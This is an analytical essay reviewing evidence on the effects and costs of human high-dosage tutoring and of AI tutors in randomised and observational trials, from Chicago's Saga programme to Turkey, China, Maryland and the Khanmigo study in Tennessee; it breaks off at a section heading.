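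Helland and Tabarrok show that the ratio of manufacturing productivity to productivity in health, education and government services grew sixfold between 1950 and 2010, and say the difference is too big to be a measurement error. They are probably right about the direction, but where output is defined by inputs, the method itself produces some of the measured stagnation. More reliable evidence is that schools doubled their staff per pupil and test scores barely moved.

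### Earlier attempts to turn teaching into a product

Only three services in Helland and Tabarrok's price data became much cheaper after 1950: telecommunications, air travel and car rental. None of them needs a worker's attention for each customer. Households have also replaced some services with machines. Helland and Tabarrok give the examples of lawnmowers and dishwashers, which do work that people used to be hired to do. Recordings have likewise replaced live performers for much of the music people hear, and people now hear far more music than they did in 1826.

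Technology has given teaching several chances to become more productive. In the 1970s, researchers in Nicaragua broadcast maths lessons by radio, with pauses in which the children answered aloud. In a randomised trial, pupils who followed the broadcasts learned far more than those in ordinary classes. Mexico's Telesecundaria has sent televised lessons to rural secondary schools since 1968. It saves labour because one teacher can look after a class in every subject, while an ordinary school needs a specialist for each. The programme still serves more than a million pupils, but mainly in places too small to support an ordinary school.

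Mass online courses had the most ambitious promoters. About 160,000 people signed up for a free Stanford course on artificial intelligence in 2011, but only about 23,000 finished it.

Georgia Tech's online master's degree in computer science, which opened in 2014 at about $7,000, kept the exams, graders and degree, and attracted thousands of students. The lectures were the cheap part of the program, and each additional student still added more work to grade.

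## What human tutoring achieves and why it stays scarce

Unlike a broadcast lesson, a tutor can respond to one pupil's mistake. Suppose a pupil solving 3(x + 2) = 15 starts by writing 3x + 2 = 15. The tutor sees that she multiplied the x by 3 but not the 2, asks how many marbles are in three bags that each hold x + 2, and sets another problem with the same trap. If she gets it right, they move on. If she stares out of the window, the tutor notices within a minute or so, and if she misses a session, someone asks where she was.

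High-dosage tutoring means frequent scheduled sessions with the same tutor, one to one or in very small groups. The best-studied version comes from Saga Education, a non-profit that grew out of a Boston charter school. *Not Too Late* (Guryan, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) tested it in Chicago high schools, where each tutor taught two pupils at a time for a full class period every day.

Guryan, Ludwig and colleagues' *Online Appendix for Not Too Late* describes the tutoring sessions. Each began with four or five minutes of warm-up problems, followed by about 40 minutes of tailored work, split between topics the pupil had not mastered in earlier years and what her regular maths class was covering. She then answered one to three test questions, and the tutor used her answers to revise the next day's lesson. A site director briefly observed every tutor each day and dealt with pupils' bad behaviour.

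Pupils from disruptive classrooms didn't gain more from the tutoring than others, so escaping noise was probably not the main reason it worked. Gains did seem larger for pupils whose classmates were at very different levels, which suggests that getting work at the right level mattered. Tutored pupils didn't report more grit, or more adults who cared about them, than the control group. These results are encouraging for software, which can also adjust the level of the work. But the estimates are imprecise, and every tutored pupil had a person waiting for her each day, so the trial can't show whether tutoring would work without one.

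### Bloom's two standard deviations

People who promote AI tutors often quote a much larger effect than any of these trials found. In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom wrote that tutoring raised achievement by two standard deviations, enough to take an average pupil to the 98th percentile. He challenged researchers to find a cheaper method that worked as well. Sal Khan, founder of the online learning charity Khan Academy, named a 2023 talk about its AI tutor after Bloom's claim.

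The two-SD figure came from the dissertations of two of Bloom's students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Paul von Hippel, a public policy professor, reread them for Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* and found that the experiments were small and well designed, and did produce gains of about two SD. Over three weeks, children learned probability or cartography from a tutor or in an ordinary class. Anania and Burke chose these topics because they were new to the children, and they tested only what they had taught, which makes large effects easier to get. An older review of tutoring studies found an average effect of 0.84 SD on tests written by the researchers and 0.27 SD on broad standardised tests.

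The tutored children also received corrections and took a second quiz if they scored below 80% or 90% on a weekly quiz, which gave them about an hour more instruction a week than the ordinary classes. A third group that had the corrections and second quizzes but no tutor beat the ordinary classes by about 1.1 SD. That leaves about 0.9 SD for the tutors, who had also received special training. Kurt VanLehn, who researches tutoring software, noted in a reassessment quoted by the blog Isegoria that only one of the six experiments in the dissertations used one-to-one tutoring.

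### What larger trials found

Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan pooled 96 randomised trials of tutoring. In the 2020 version of their study, the average effect was 0.37 SD, and no trial reached two SD. Later estimates are a little lower. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) gives roughly 0.3 SD, which is three times the effect of a typical education programme. The effect varies by age, however. The American Institute for Boys and Men reports 0.41 SD for the youngest pupils and 0.13 SD for grades 6 to 11, mostly because tutoring in reading helps less as children get older.

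The Chicago trials are impressive because tutoring worked with teenagers. In two successive years, Guryan and colleagues randomly assigned a total of 5,343 pupils either to be offered a place or to a control group. Only about four in ten of those offered a place attended any sessions. Most of the others had enrolled at a different school or had a timetable clash, and very few refused. Maths scores rose by an average of 0.12 SD across everyone offered a place. The pupils who never came can't have gained much, so the researchers attributed the whole gain to those who attended, an average of 0.28 SD per pupil (0.18 in the first trial and 0.40 in the second).

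Participants' grades in their ordinary maths classes rose by about half a point on a four-point scale, and they failed about half as many maths courses. In eleventh grade, a year or two later, they were still 0.23 SD ahead. Reading scores didn't change, and the effect on graduation was too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### What happens when programmes grow

The gains from tutoring shrink as programmes get bigger. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) covers 265 randomised trials. The average effect was 0.55 SD in programmes for fewer than 100 pupils, 0.32 SD for 100 to 399, 0.25 SD for 400 to 999, and 0.14 SD for 1,000 or more. When only American programmes and standardised tests were included, the averages for the two largest groups were 0.21 and 0.16 SD. Only nine trials covered 1,000 pupils or more, so the estimate for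 that group is shaky.

Some of this fall comes from the way researchers measure effects. Small trials often recruit pupils with similar scores, and a narrow spread of scores makes the same gain look bigger in standard deviations. Kraft and colleagues also used the effect of being offered tutoring wherever they could, and by that measure the effect in the Chicago trials is 0.12 SD, not 0.28. Saga's results are therefore in line with those of other large programmes. Much of the gap between 0.28 and 0.16 arises because 0.28 is the effect on pupils who attended, while 0.16 is based, where possible, on all pupils who were invited.

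The pandemic led to a much bigger test of tutoring. American districts received about $190 billion in federal relief, and by one estimate they had spent over $3 billion of it on tutoring by 2022. The results that Kraft and colleagues reviewed are poor. In eight districts that tutored more than 12,000 pupils in 2022–23, the average gains were 0.03 SD in maths and 0.07 SD in reading, neither clearly different from zero. Britain's National Tutoring Programme raised primary pupils' scores by 0.06 SD in maths and 0.03 SD in English, but did not raise those of 14- to 16-year-olds. A state-wide scheme in Victoria, Australia, had no significant effect.

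Programmes that researchers helped to run did better. The University of Chicago Education Lab and the research organisation MDRC have randomised more than 27,000 pupils in eight school systems, according to the Overdeck Family Foundation's *Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report 2023-24*, and both the standard and the cheaper kinds of tutoring worked. Early results from Chicago and Fulton County, Georgia, showed a gain of two-thirds of a school year in maths, K-12 Dive reported. But the Education Lab's *PLI Interim Report* (2025) says the amount of tutoring pupils receive "falls far short" of what they would need for the full benefit.

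Pupils got too little tutoring before the pandemic too. Between 2008 and 2012, four large districts paid private companies $1,100 to $2,000 per pupil for tutoring, and Education Next reports that pupils got an average of half an hour a week. Because the districts paid per pupil, the companies saved money by giving each tutor several children at once. Only Chicago's pupils gained, by 0.06 SD. In Kraft and colleagues' trials, programmes for 100 to 399 pupils provided an average of 39 hours of tutoring and those for more than 1,000 provided 27, while Saga's timetable allowed for about 135.

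Those hours are hard to find in a school week. Tutoring outside the school day had effects 0.19 SD smaller than tutoring during it, other features being equal, but tutoring during the day has to replace something. Many of the Chicago pupils gave up an elective such as art or physical education, and few could do that two years in a row and still take all the courses they needed to graduate.

A national tutoring programme would also have to find enough tutors. Saga paid its tutors $17,000 plus benefits for the school year, and most were recent graduates willing to take low pay for a year of public service. It had about 1,200 applicants for 139 jobs. Its lowest-ranked hires taught about as well as its highest-ranked, so it could probably have hired more without getting worse tutors. But American public schools have about 49 million pupils, and schools in districts that offer high-dosage tutoring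 give it to about 28% of theirs. Covering that share nationwide at Saga's 13 pupils per tutor would take about a million tutors, and it is hard to believe that so many people would do the job for $17,000. CommonWealth Beacon's *Study shows technology can help scale tutoring efforts* quotes one of the Chicago researchers as saying that tutors have been in short supply since the pandemic.

Low dosage and poor staffing don't fully explain why some tutoring programmes achieve little. Nashville used its own teachers as tutors, filled the posts, and got pupils to attend regularly. Reading scores rose by 0.09 SD, and maths scores didn't rise.

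### What a place costs

Guryan and colleagues published Saga's planned budget for the two years of their trials, which assumed 1,800 places. Divided by that number, it gives the following costs:

| Item | Cost per place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tutors' pay and benefits | $1,689 | 49% |
| Programme management | $725 | 21% |
| Data and instructional support | $298 | 9% |
| Recruitment and training | $193 | 6% |
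| Curriculum | $181 | 5% |
| Travel, publicity and other | $151 | 4% |
| Administration | $144 | 4% |
| Supplies | $80 | 2% |
| Total | $3,461 | 100% |

Tutors' pay is only half the cost, but most of the rest is wages for managers, trainers and curriculum writers. A tutoring place covers a single subject and costs about a fifth of the $17,000 that Chicago was spending on each pupil's whole education.

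At $3,500 for a gain of 0.28 SD, 0.1 SD costs $1,250. The first trial gives about $1,940 and the second $875. These figures understate the cost, because the gain is per participant and the cost is per place. With 1,396 participants in 1,800 places, the cost per participant was about $4,460, or about $1,600 per 0.1 SD. An AI tutor should therefore be judged against a gain of about 0.3 SD at $1,250 to $1,600 per 0.1 SD. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that the AI tutor they tested costs roughly $15 a pupil per year.

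Even at this price, human tutoring seems to be a good investment. Guryan and colleagues estimated that the higher scores would add $11,500 to $25,700 to a pupil's lifetime earnings in present value, several times the cost. This depends on test gains raising pay as they have in the past, and no one has yet followed these pupils into work. The school district also pays now, while the pupil and the tax authorities receive the gains decades later. In 2021, Chicago announced $50 million for more than 500 tutors, which would have paid for only about 14,000 pupils, less than a tenth of the district's enrolment.

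### Replacing half of the tutor's time with software

The most promising way to cut the cost so far is to halve each pupil's time with the tutor. Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Technology Facilitate Scale*, tested a version of Saga's programme in Chicago and New York in which four pupils shared one tutor. Two worked with the tutor while the other two used ALEKS, a maths program that adapts its problems to each pupil, and the pairs swapped every day. Each tutor could then take about 24 pupils instead of 13.

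In 2018–19, the first year, participants gained 0.23 SD in maths, close to the 0.28 SD from daily tutoring. The difference could easily be chance. The cost per pupil was about 30% lower than for daily tutoring. The schools closed in March 2020, before the second year's pupils could take their tests. By mid-year, those pupils' grades had risen about as much as the first group's.

The software pupils may still have lost something, since their maths grades improved only about half as much as those of pupils in the earlier trials. No one has randomly assigned pupils to one version or the other, so the comparison is between different schools in different years. The schools also left out pupils who had failed most of their courses or missed most of the previous year. The cost per unit of learning fell by less than the cost per pupil. Social Programs That Work (2024), which reviews trials of social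 programmes, puts the mixed version at $2,600 a pupil, or about $1,130 per 0.1 SD, only 10% below the $1,250 for daily tutoring.

Saga's own price had fallen further, to $1,800 per pupil, by 2023. Part of that drop came from AmeriCorps, a federal service programme that contributed $15,000 for each tutor. Spread over 24 pupils, that is about $625 each, so the full cost was still about $2,400. The rest of the saving was a real but one-off gain. If wages and the other costs rise by 2% a year, they cancel out a 30% saving in about 18 years.

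Doing this again would mean giving the software an even larger share of the time, and there are signs that this gets harder. In an earlier meta-analysis, ALEKS raised scores by an average of only 0.08 SD, with larger gains where pupils spent less time on it. Bhatt and colleagues suspect that pupils tire of software sooner than of a person who knows them. Even on software days, the pupils in this trial sat at the same table as their tutor.

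## What students learn from an AI tutor

ALEKS, the maths program from the Chicago and New York trial, could not discuss a pupil's mistakes with her. Brookings, a Washington think tank, explains that older tutoring programs pick their replies from a script, so they struggle with unforeseen questions. A language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, writes a new reply to each message.

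### How an AI tutor handles a mistake

In the earlier example, a pupil turns 3(x + 2) = 15 into 3x + 2 = 15. The software has given her this problem either because her teacher assigned it or because she has been getting similar ones wrong. When she types in her working, the software sends the language model the problem, her attempt, the conversation so far and, in the better tutors, a correct solution with a teacher's notes on common mistakes. If all goes well, the reply points to the error without correcting it, for example by asking what the 3 multiplies. If she still can't see it, she gets a bigger hint, and after that perhaps a worked example with different numbers. Then she tries another problem where it is easy to make the same mistake.

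The developers also give the model a standing instruction not to give away the answer. Without it, a general chatbot will usually solve the equation, since most people who type one in want the solution. The US National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) describes safeguards of this kind, but warns that models still give inaccurate information and poor tutoring advice. A pupil who is tired of hints can also usually open an ordinary chatbot in another window.

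How the software fits into practice also seems to matter. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils. The most encouraging results on a later test came when the AI tutor was part of mastery practice, in which pupils must show they can do one kind of problem before moving on. But these gains were only marginally significant and came mostly on material the pupils had practised.

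### Explaining the work or doing it

An AI tutor can help a student learn more from each minute of study by explaining the material and correcting her mistakes. It can also reduce her learning by doing the work for her, so that she practises less.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) presents a small model of a student who cares about both the quality of her essay and what she knows. Without AI, even a student who cares only about her grade learns something, because she has to read and write to get a good one. If AI writes the essay, her own reading no longer improves it, so she reads and writes less. In the model, she delegates the essay when the AI's version is good enough compared with her own, and the more she values knowing the subject, the better the AI's version has to be.

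If the loss from delegating is bigger than the gain from better explanations, the student suffers a learning penalty: she does worse on her own after working with AI than she would have done after working without it. The best-known example comes from a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. They worked with 839 high-school pupils in Turkey over four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised it, and then they took a test without books or laptops. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise in one of three ways:

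- with their textbook and notes
- with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4
- with a restricted GPT-4 tutor, which had teachers' solutions and hints and an instruction not to give the answer

During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with textbooks, and pupils with the restricted tutor scored 127% higher. On the test, the ordinary chatbot's users scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and the restricted tutor's users scored about the same. Bailey (2026), in *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier*, thinks the ordinary chatbot's users probably did worse because they relied on it too much, asking for answers, copying them and moving on. Many of those answers were also wrong, since GPT-4 got only about half of the practice problems right.

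The restricted tutor in this trial more than doubled pupils' practice scores, but they did no better on the test than pupils who used a textbook. People who cite the trial in favour of restricted tutors tend to leave out the test result. A school that judged the tutor by practice scores alone would have greatly overestimated how much pupils learned from it.

### Trials in which students learned more

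The most impressive gains come from a Harvard physics course. In autumn 2023, Gregory Kestin and colleagues had 194 undergraduates learn one topic in class and another at home with an AI tutor, with the topics swapped for half the students (summarised in Shimabukuro 2025). In class, students worked through problems with experienced instructors on hand. Students usually learn more this way than from lectures, so the study compared the AI tutor with a strong alternative. According to KQED, students learned more than twice as much with the AI tutor, in less time, and felt more engaged.

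This result is striking, but narrow. The tutor ran on GPT-4, and the course's instructors built it around the unit's exact objectives, problems and feedback, as Potkalitsky points out in *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?* The researchers tested students on each lesson's topic immediately after the lesson. Harvard undergraduates are also about as likely as any students to keep working unsupervised.

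Owen Henkel and colleagues ran a much longer trial in Ghana with about 1,000 pupils in grades 3 to 9 at 11 schools. In some of the schools, pupils spent two half-hour sessions a week for eight months on maths with Rori, a WhatsApp chatbot. When a pupil gets a question wrong, Rori first offers a hint and gives the worked solution only if the pupil is still stuck, according to Edtech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation*. The other schools carried on as usual. Pupils who used Rori gained 0.37 SD more than the others, which is more than the average for human tutoring. But they also got an extra hour of maths a week, and the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the extra hour. With only 11 schools, differences between schools could also account for some of the gap.

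The World Bank's trial in Edo State, Nigeria, has the same difficulty. Martín De Simone and colleagues offered first-year senior secondary pupils in nine public schools after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. Teachers supervised the sessions, which ran for six weeks. Pupils in the programme gained 0.23 SD more in English than pupils without the sessions. The researchers suggested that if the effect kept growing over a full school year, it could equal one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. The estimate is that high partly because pupils there learn little in an ordinary year, and it assumes that they would learn as much from the sessions in the sixth month as in the first.

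The Medly trials in England controlled better for study time. Medly is a commercial tutor for science GCSEs, the exams English pupils take at 16. It sets practice questions that need written answers, marks them by the exam board's criteria and adjusts the difficulty. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, randomly assigned individual pupils either to use Medly or to revise however they liked. They asked both groups to spend about 30 minutes a week on the same topic for four weeks. Some control pupils used other revision websites, so the study compared Medly with ordinary modern revision. On a new 35-mark test, the Medly pupils averaged 13.95 and the others 11.39, a difference of 0.33 SD. Poorer pupils gained about as much as others.

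Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, only 644 took the second, and the dropout rate was higher in the control group (33%) than in the Medly group (28%). The measured effect is too big if the strongest control pupils dropped out, and too small if the weakest did. The test was also limited to the topics that Medly had covered, like the tests in the experiments behind Bloom's claim. The pupils had already learned the material in class, so the trials measured revision rather than first-time teaching.

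### Tests a week later

Contractor and Reyes studied what happens when students use an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions but cannot save time with it. In spring 2025, they recruited 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, a selective American liberal arts college. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Only half could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. All then took a short test without help. A week later they returned for an unannounced longer test and second essay, again without help.

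The students with AI scored 0.28 SD higher on the first test and 0.21 SD higher a week later. Their second essays, written without help, were also 0.24 SD better. Both groups spent nearly all of the 35 minutes on the task, but the students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. They also enjoyed the task more.

Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about a fifth of the first gain, because students who had used AI were more likely to break the rules on the test that followed. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so cheating did not inflate that result, but with about 200 students it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

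The researchers then read the chat logs. Of the students who used AI, 61% used it to explain things, 9% had it write the essay, and 27% did both. This is how their scores compared with those of the students without AI:

| How students used AI | First essay, with AI | Test a week later | Second essay, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | +0.09 SD | +0.24 SD | +0.23 SD |
| Both | +0.89 SD | +0.28 SD | +0.25 SD |
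| Delegation | +1.50 SD | −0.24 SD | −0.14 SD |

The students who delegated the work to the chatbot handed in by far the best essays but showed no learning gains a week later. This evidence is suggestive at most, because students chose how to use the chatbot and only about half a dozen delegated everything. With so few, a couple of tired students could have produced the negative numbers.

Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly steer students towards one use or the other. Contractor and Reyes gathered six. In four, steering students towards tutoring raised their later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. The Turkish trial counts as one of these because students with its restricted tutor scored 0.18 SD higher than those with the ordinary chatbot. In the fifth, a tutor that guided students step by step taught them no more than ChatGPT did. In the sixth, written advice reduced how often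 students pasted questions into the chatbot but didn't improve their exam results. However, written advice raised test scores by 0.22 SD in one of the four successful experiments. Steering helped in most of these experiments, but six are too few to show which kind works best.

Students also misjudge what AI does for them. The Middlebury students who had not used AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points. The actual gain in the second session was 3.9 points.

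Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments in which students studied with AI and then took a test without it. The average gain was 0.19 SD, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. This is about twice the effect of a typical education programme and two thirds of the effect of human tutoring. The gains may be smaller when schools use AI tutors day to day, as with human tutoring. In a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, Oreopoulos and Low found gains of 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year.

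### Two and a half years of homework in China

In all these trials, researchers or teachers set the task and usually supervised it, but most students use AI alone, on homework, with a chatbot they choose themselves. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. They had each pupil's homework marks, time spent on homework, and results in monthly closed-book exams. Pupils started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in a pupil's results after she started with the change over the same months among pupils who had not started.

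Pupils who took up AI got 18% higher marks for homework and finished it 30% faster. Within six months, their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20%. Their scores fell by 18% on the high school entrance exam and by 24% on the university entrance exam. Strömberg and colleagues found that the full loss took about two years to appear.

The losses occurred mainly among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework exceptionally fast and got high marks on it, as though a chatbot had done it. Users who spent about as long on homework as pupils without AI lost little. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, they did just as well in exams and had not been better students to begin with. Scores fell by 27% in social sciences, 22% in science and maths, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese.

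The pupils decided when to start using AI, so this was not a randomised trial. A pupil who was losing interest in school might turn to AI and also do worse in exams, and the method would count the whole fall as an effect of AI. But it would be odd if so many pupils lost interest just as they took up AI, while those who kept up their homework time did not. AI probably caused most of the loss, though the exact size of its effect is uncertain.

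Losses on this scale would make schooling more expensive. Homework is cheap because pupils do it without a teacher present. If it stops teaching them anything, schools will have to pay staff to supervise some of that practice.

### The Maryland trial

The largest randomised trial at a university also had the worst result. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. The university's provost requested the study before offering its AI assistant to all 40,000 students (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Half of the instructors, chosen at random, added the assistant to their course websites in autumn 2025. It ran on GPT-4o and looked up its answers in materials the instructor chose, such as readings and lecture recordings.

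The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses before assigning them. In sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant got final grades 0.37 SD lower. When the researchers included groups in which the courses were only similar, grades were 0.29 SD lower, a difference that would not pass the usual test of significance. Homework marks did not improve either. In the matched sections, students with access also viewed fewer course pages, and their participation in discussions, assignments and quizzes on the course website was 0.90 SD lower. Grades fell more than twice as much for first-generation students, whose parents did not go to college, as for other students.

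The students who used the assistant mostly treated it as a search engine. About 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 11% were for practice or help preparing for tests. Only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work, the part of tutoring that a textbook can't provide.

Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, doubts that the assistant caused the fall in grades. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), he accepts that randomising instructors was a sound and ambitious design. But only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those had just one session. It gave direct answers unless the instructor switched it to a tutoring mode, and only two instructors had that mode on at the end of term. In his view, the experiment was therefore not a test of tutoring, and a large effect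 from a tool that so few students used lacks "face validity".

The arithmetic supports him. If only users were affected, and they were 15% of the class, they would have had to lose an average of about 2.5 SD (0.37 ÷ 0.15) to lower the class average by 0.37 SD, which is more than the gain Bloom claimed for one-to-one tutoring. The University of Maryland also reports that grades were lower even among students who had access but never used it.

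The assistant's presence on the course website could have changed behaviour even if nobody opened it. Students might have taken it as permission to use ChatGPT for everything, or instructors might have relied on it to answer questions. Chance may also have produced much of the fall. The trial had thousands of students but only 15 instructors in each group, and instructors differ in how strictly they grade and how many quizzes they set. If a few strict graders, or a few instructors who rarely used the website, happened to be in the group with the assistant, the results would look like this. A common exam across sections would have removed the differences in grading.

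The Maryland result is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring harms students, but much better evidence that very little tutoring happens when a university just adds a chatbot to its courses.

### Why the results differ

The studies reach such different results partly because they asked different questions.

| Study | Model | Compared with | Study time | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
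| Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, Turkey | GPT-4 | Textbook and notes | Fixed | 17% lower with ordinary chatbot, no change with restricted tutor |
| Kestin and colleagues, Harvard | GPT-4 | Class with instructors | Free, shorter with AI | Gain more than doubled |
| Henkel and colleagues, Ghana | Rori, largely prepared lessons | Ordinary schooling | One extra hour a week | +0.37 SD |
| De Simone and colleagues, Nigeria | GPT-4 | No after-school sessions | Extra sessions | +0.23 SD |
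| Harrison and colleagues, England | Several, unnamed | Pupils' own revision | Similar by design | +0.33 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes, Middlebury | GPT-4o | Same task without AI | Fixed | +0.28 SD, then +0.21 SD after a week |
| Strömberg and colleagues, China | Pupils' own choice | Pupils not yet using AI | Free, 30% shorter with AI | 20% lower in monthly exams |
| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | GPT-4o | Courses without the assistant | Free | −0.37 SD in matched sections (final grades) |

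An AI tutor looks better compared with nothing than with a good textbook or a teacher. Some trials have no group without AI. In a Taiwanese programming course that The Hechinger Report covered, every student had the same AI tutor, and the researchers varied only whether the order of the problems adapted to the student. Such a trial can show that choosing problems well matters, but not whether the tutor helps students learn.

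The comparison also determines what we can learn about cost from a trial. In Bowen's terms, the Ghanaian, Nigerian and English trials tested an output-enhancing change, because pupils kept their teachers and got software in addition. Cutting costs requires an input-conserving change, one that uses less of a teacher's time. Only the Harvard trial replaced a class with an AI tutor, and it did so for one lesson per student, using material that instructors had spent time preparing.

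Time explains much of the gap between the Middlebury and Chinese results. At Middlebury, one session without AI raised test scores by 1.02 SD, and students who used AI gained about another 0.41 SD, so they learned roughly 40% more in the same time. If Chinese pupils also learned 40% more per minute of homework but spent 30% less time on it, they would learn about 98% as much as before (0.7 × 1.4). In this rough calculation, the shorter homework time cancels the entire benefit of better explanations, even if pupils do all the work themselves. Since exam scores actually fell by 20%, many pupils must also have learned less per minute, as happens when they delegate the work.

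Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026) found in *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* that studying with AI crowded out other learning activities and left exam results unchanged on average. Students who pasted practice questions into the chatbot tried more questions but did worse in the final exam.

Whether students have AI during the test matters most. In both Turkey and China, marks went up on work done with AI and down on exams without it. Homework marks, practice scores and time saved will therefore make AI tutors look more effective than they are. Because people will have AI at work, unaided tests are arguably the wrong measure of some skills, such as formatting references. But a pupil who can't do fractions without help will struggle to learn algebra, and won't notice when the AI is wrong.

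### What trials of older models leave open

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. None of the trials that name their model used one from 2026, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. Tutors no longer get half of their maths problems wrong, as the ordinary chatbot in Turkey did in 2023. Newer models should make fewer mistakes and be better at working out why a pupil made an error, so these trials may well understate the gains from the tutors that pupils can use now.

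Better AI models are better at doing students' work as well as at tutoring. In Contractor and Reyes's model, a student delegates when the AI's essay is good enough compared with her own, so a better AI leads stronger students to delegate too. Strömberg and colleagues already found especially large losses among high-achieving pupils. We can't infer from a trial of an old model how much a new one will improve tutoring or increase delegation, and nobody knows which effect will grow faster.

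Because the software keeps changing, Harrison and colleagues propose running many small randomised trials, each lasting a few weeks, and repeating them with each new version. Their Medly trials show that teachers can do this during ordinary schoolwork. Short trials should be good at detecting whether a new model explains things better, but they are less suited to detecting a penalty like the one in China, which took about two years to appear in full. By then, most pupils will have moved on to a different model.

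## How much students use an AI tutor, and what the learning costs

In most of the trials so far, researchers or teachers made sure that students spent the planned time with the AI tutor. A school that buys a licence can't count on that much use. It also pays for every pupil with an account, whether or not she uses it, so low usage raises the cost per unit of learning. Schools have been buying AI tutors anyway. Khan Academy's chief learning officer told K-12 Dive that the number of school pupils using Khanmigo rose from 40,000 in 2023–24 to 700,000 a year later. At that point, Khan Academy had not yet tested it in a randomised trial.

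### The Khanmigo trial

Oreopoulos and Low ran their trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026. The pupils were below grade level in maths and already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes with a teacher or remedial specialist, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo available, while the other grades carried on as before. Randomising 53 grades rather than thousands of individual pupils makes the results less precise.

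In the control classes, some teachers taught small groups or handed out worksheets, and 14 of the 18 schools also used practice software such as Waggle, IXL, Zearn or DeltaMath, none of which had a conversational tutor. The trial therefore compared Khan Academy with what a district would otherwise have done.

Khan Academy imported each pupil's latest test scores and assigned problems at that level. Pupils could open Khanmigo from a chat icon or a "Tutor Me" button, and it offered hints and questions but not answers.

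Pupils in the Khan Academy grades gained 0.06 SD more per school year than the others. The gain was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when practice also rose from about 6 hours a year to 11. The second-year gain is statistically significant, but the two-year average isn't, and the difference between the years could be chance. The results also call for caution because the test used to measure the gains determined which problems pupils practised. The state's own maths test wasn't used to choose problems, but its results were not ready when the paper came out.

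These averages include pupils who did well enough to leave the remedial sessions. In the second year, the average pupil in the trial was in the sessions for only 61% of her terms. Dividing 0.084 by 0.61 gives about 0.14 SD for a pupil who took part all year, if pupils gained nothing more from the programme after leaving.

### What pupils typed to the tutor

For the second year, the researchers matched the messages of 563 pupils to the problems they were working on. Of these pupils, 96% wrote to Khanmigo at least once. But the typical pupil used it on only a third of the days she practised, and in only 17% of the exercises in which she made a mistake. This is what the messages contained:

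| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer, or similar | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to maths | 9.3% |

One pupil asked for an essay on the history of pizza. Bare answers are harder to judge. A pupil who types "2, 10" when Khanmigo asks for the sides of a rectangle may be making as little effort as possible, but she is also using a tutor that teaches by asking questions as it is meant to be used.

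The pupils sent about 94,500 messages over the year, an average of 168 each, of which about 24 per pupil contained a question or some reasoning. A few heavy users raise these averages, so the typical pupil sent fewer. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, describes the usual pattern, in which many pupils first tried to make Khanmigo give them the answer and largely stopped using it when it wouldn't.

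### Why practice probably explains the gain

The trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so it can't directly separate the effect of the AI tutor from the effect of practice. Oreopoulos and Low credit the practice mainly because the gain, 0.0072 SD per hour on Khan Academy, is about as big as practice alone would produce. An earlier study of the site without the AI tutor, using the same test, found 0.0047 SD per hour on average and 0.0086 in the classrooms where students mastered the most skills per hour. If Khanmigo had helped a lot, the gain per hour in Tennessee should have been larger.

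The earlier study found that weaker pupils gained less per hour, and every pupil in the Tennessee trial was behind, so 0.0072 is a good result for them. Oreopoulos and Low attribute this to the supervised sessions, which is plausible, but Khanmigo could also have made a small contribution.

They also found that, among pupils who used Khan Academy, those who mastered more skills per week gained more. Once the researchers accounted for this, the number of chats with Khanmigo did not predict gains. This is weaker evidence, because pupils chose how much to chat and the most confused ones may have chatted more. The best argument that Khanmigo had little effect is that a tutor can't do much through two dozen substantial messages a year. How well Khanmigo teaches pupils who do talk to it is still unknown.

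### Khan's reading and the redesign

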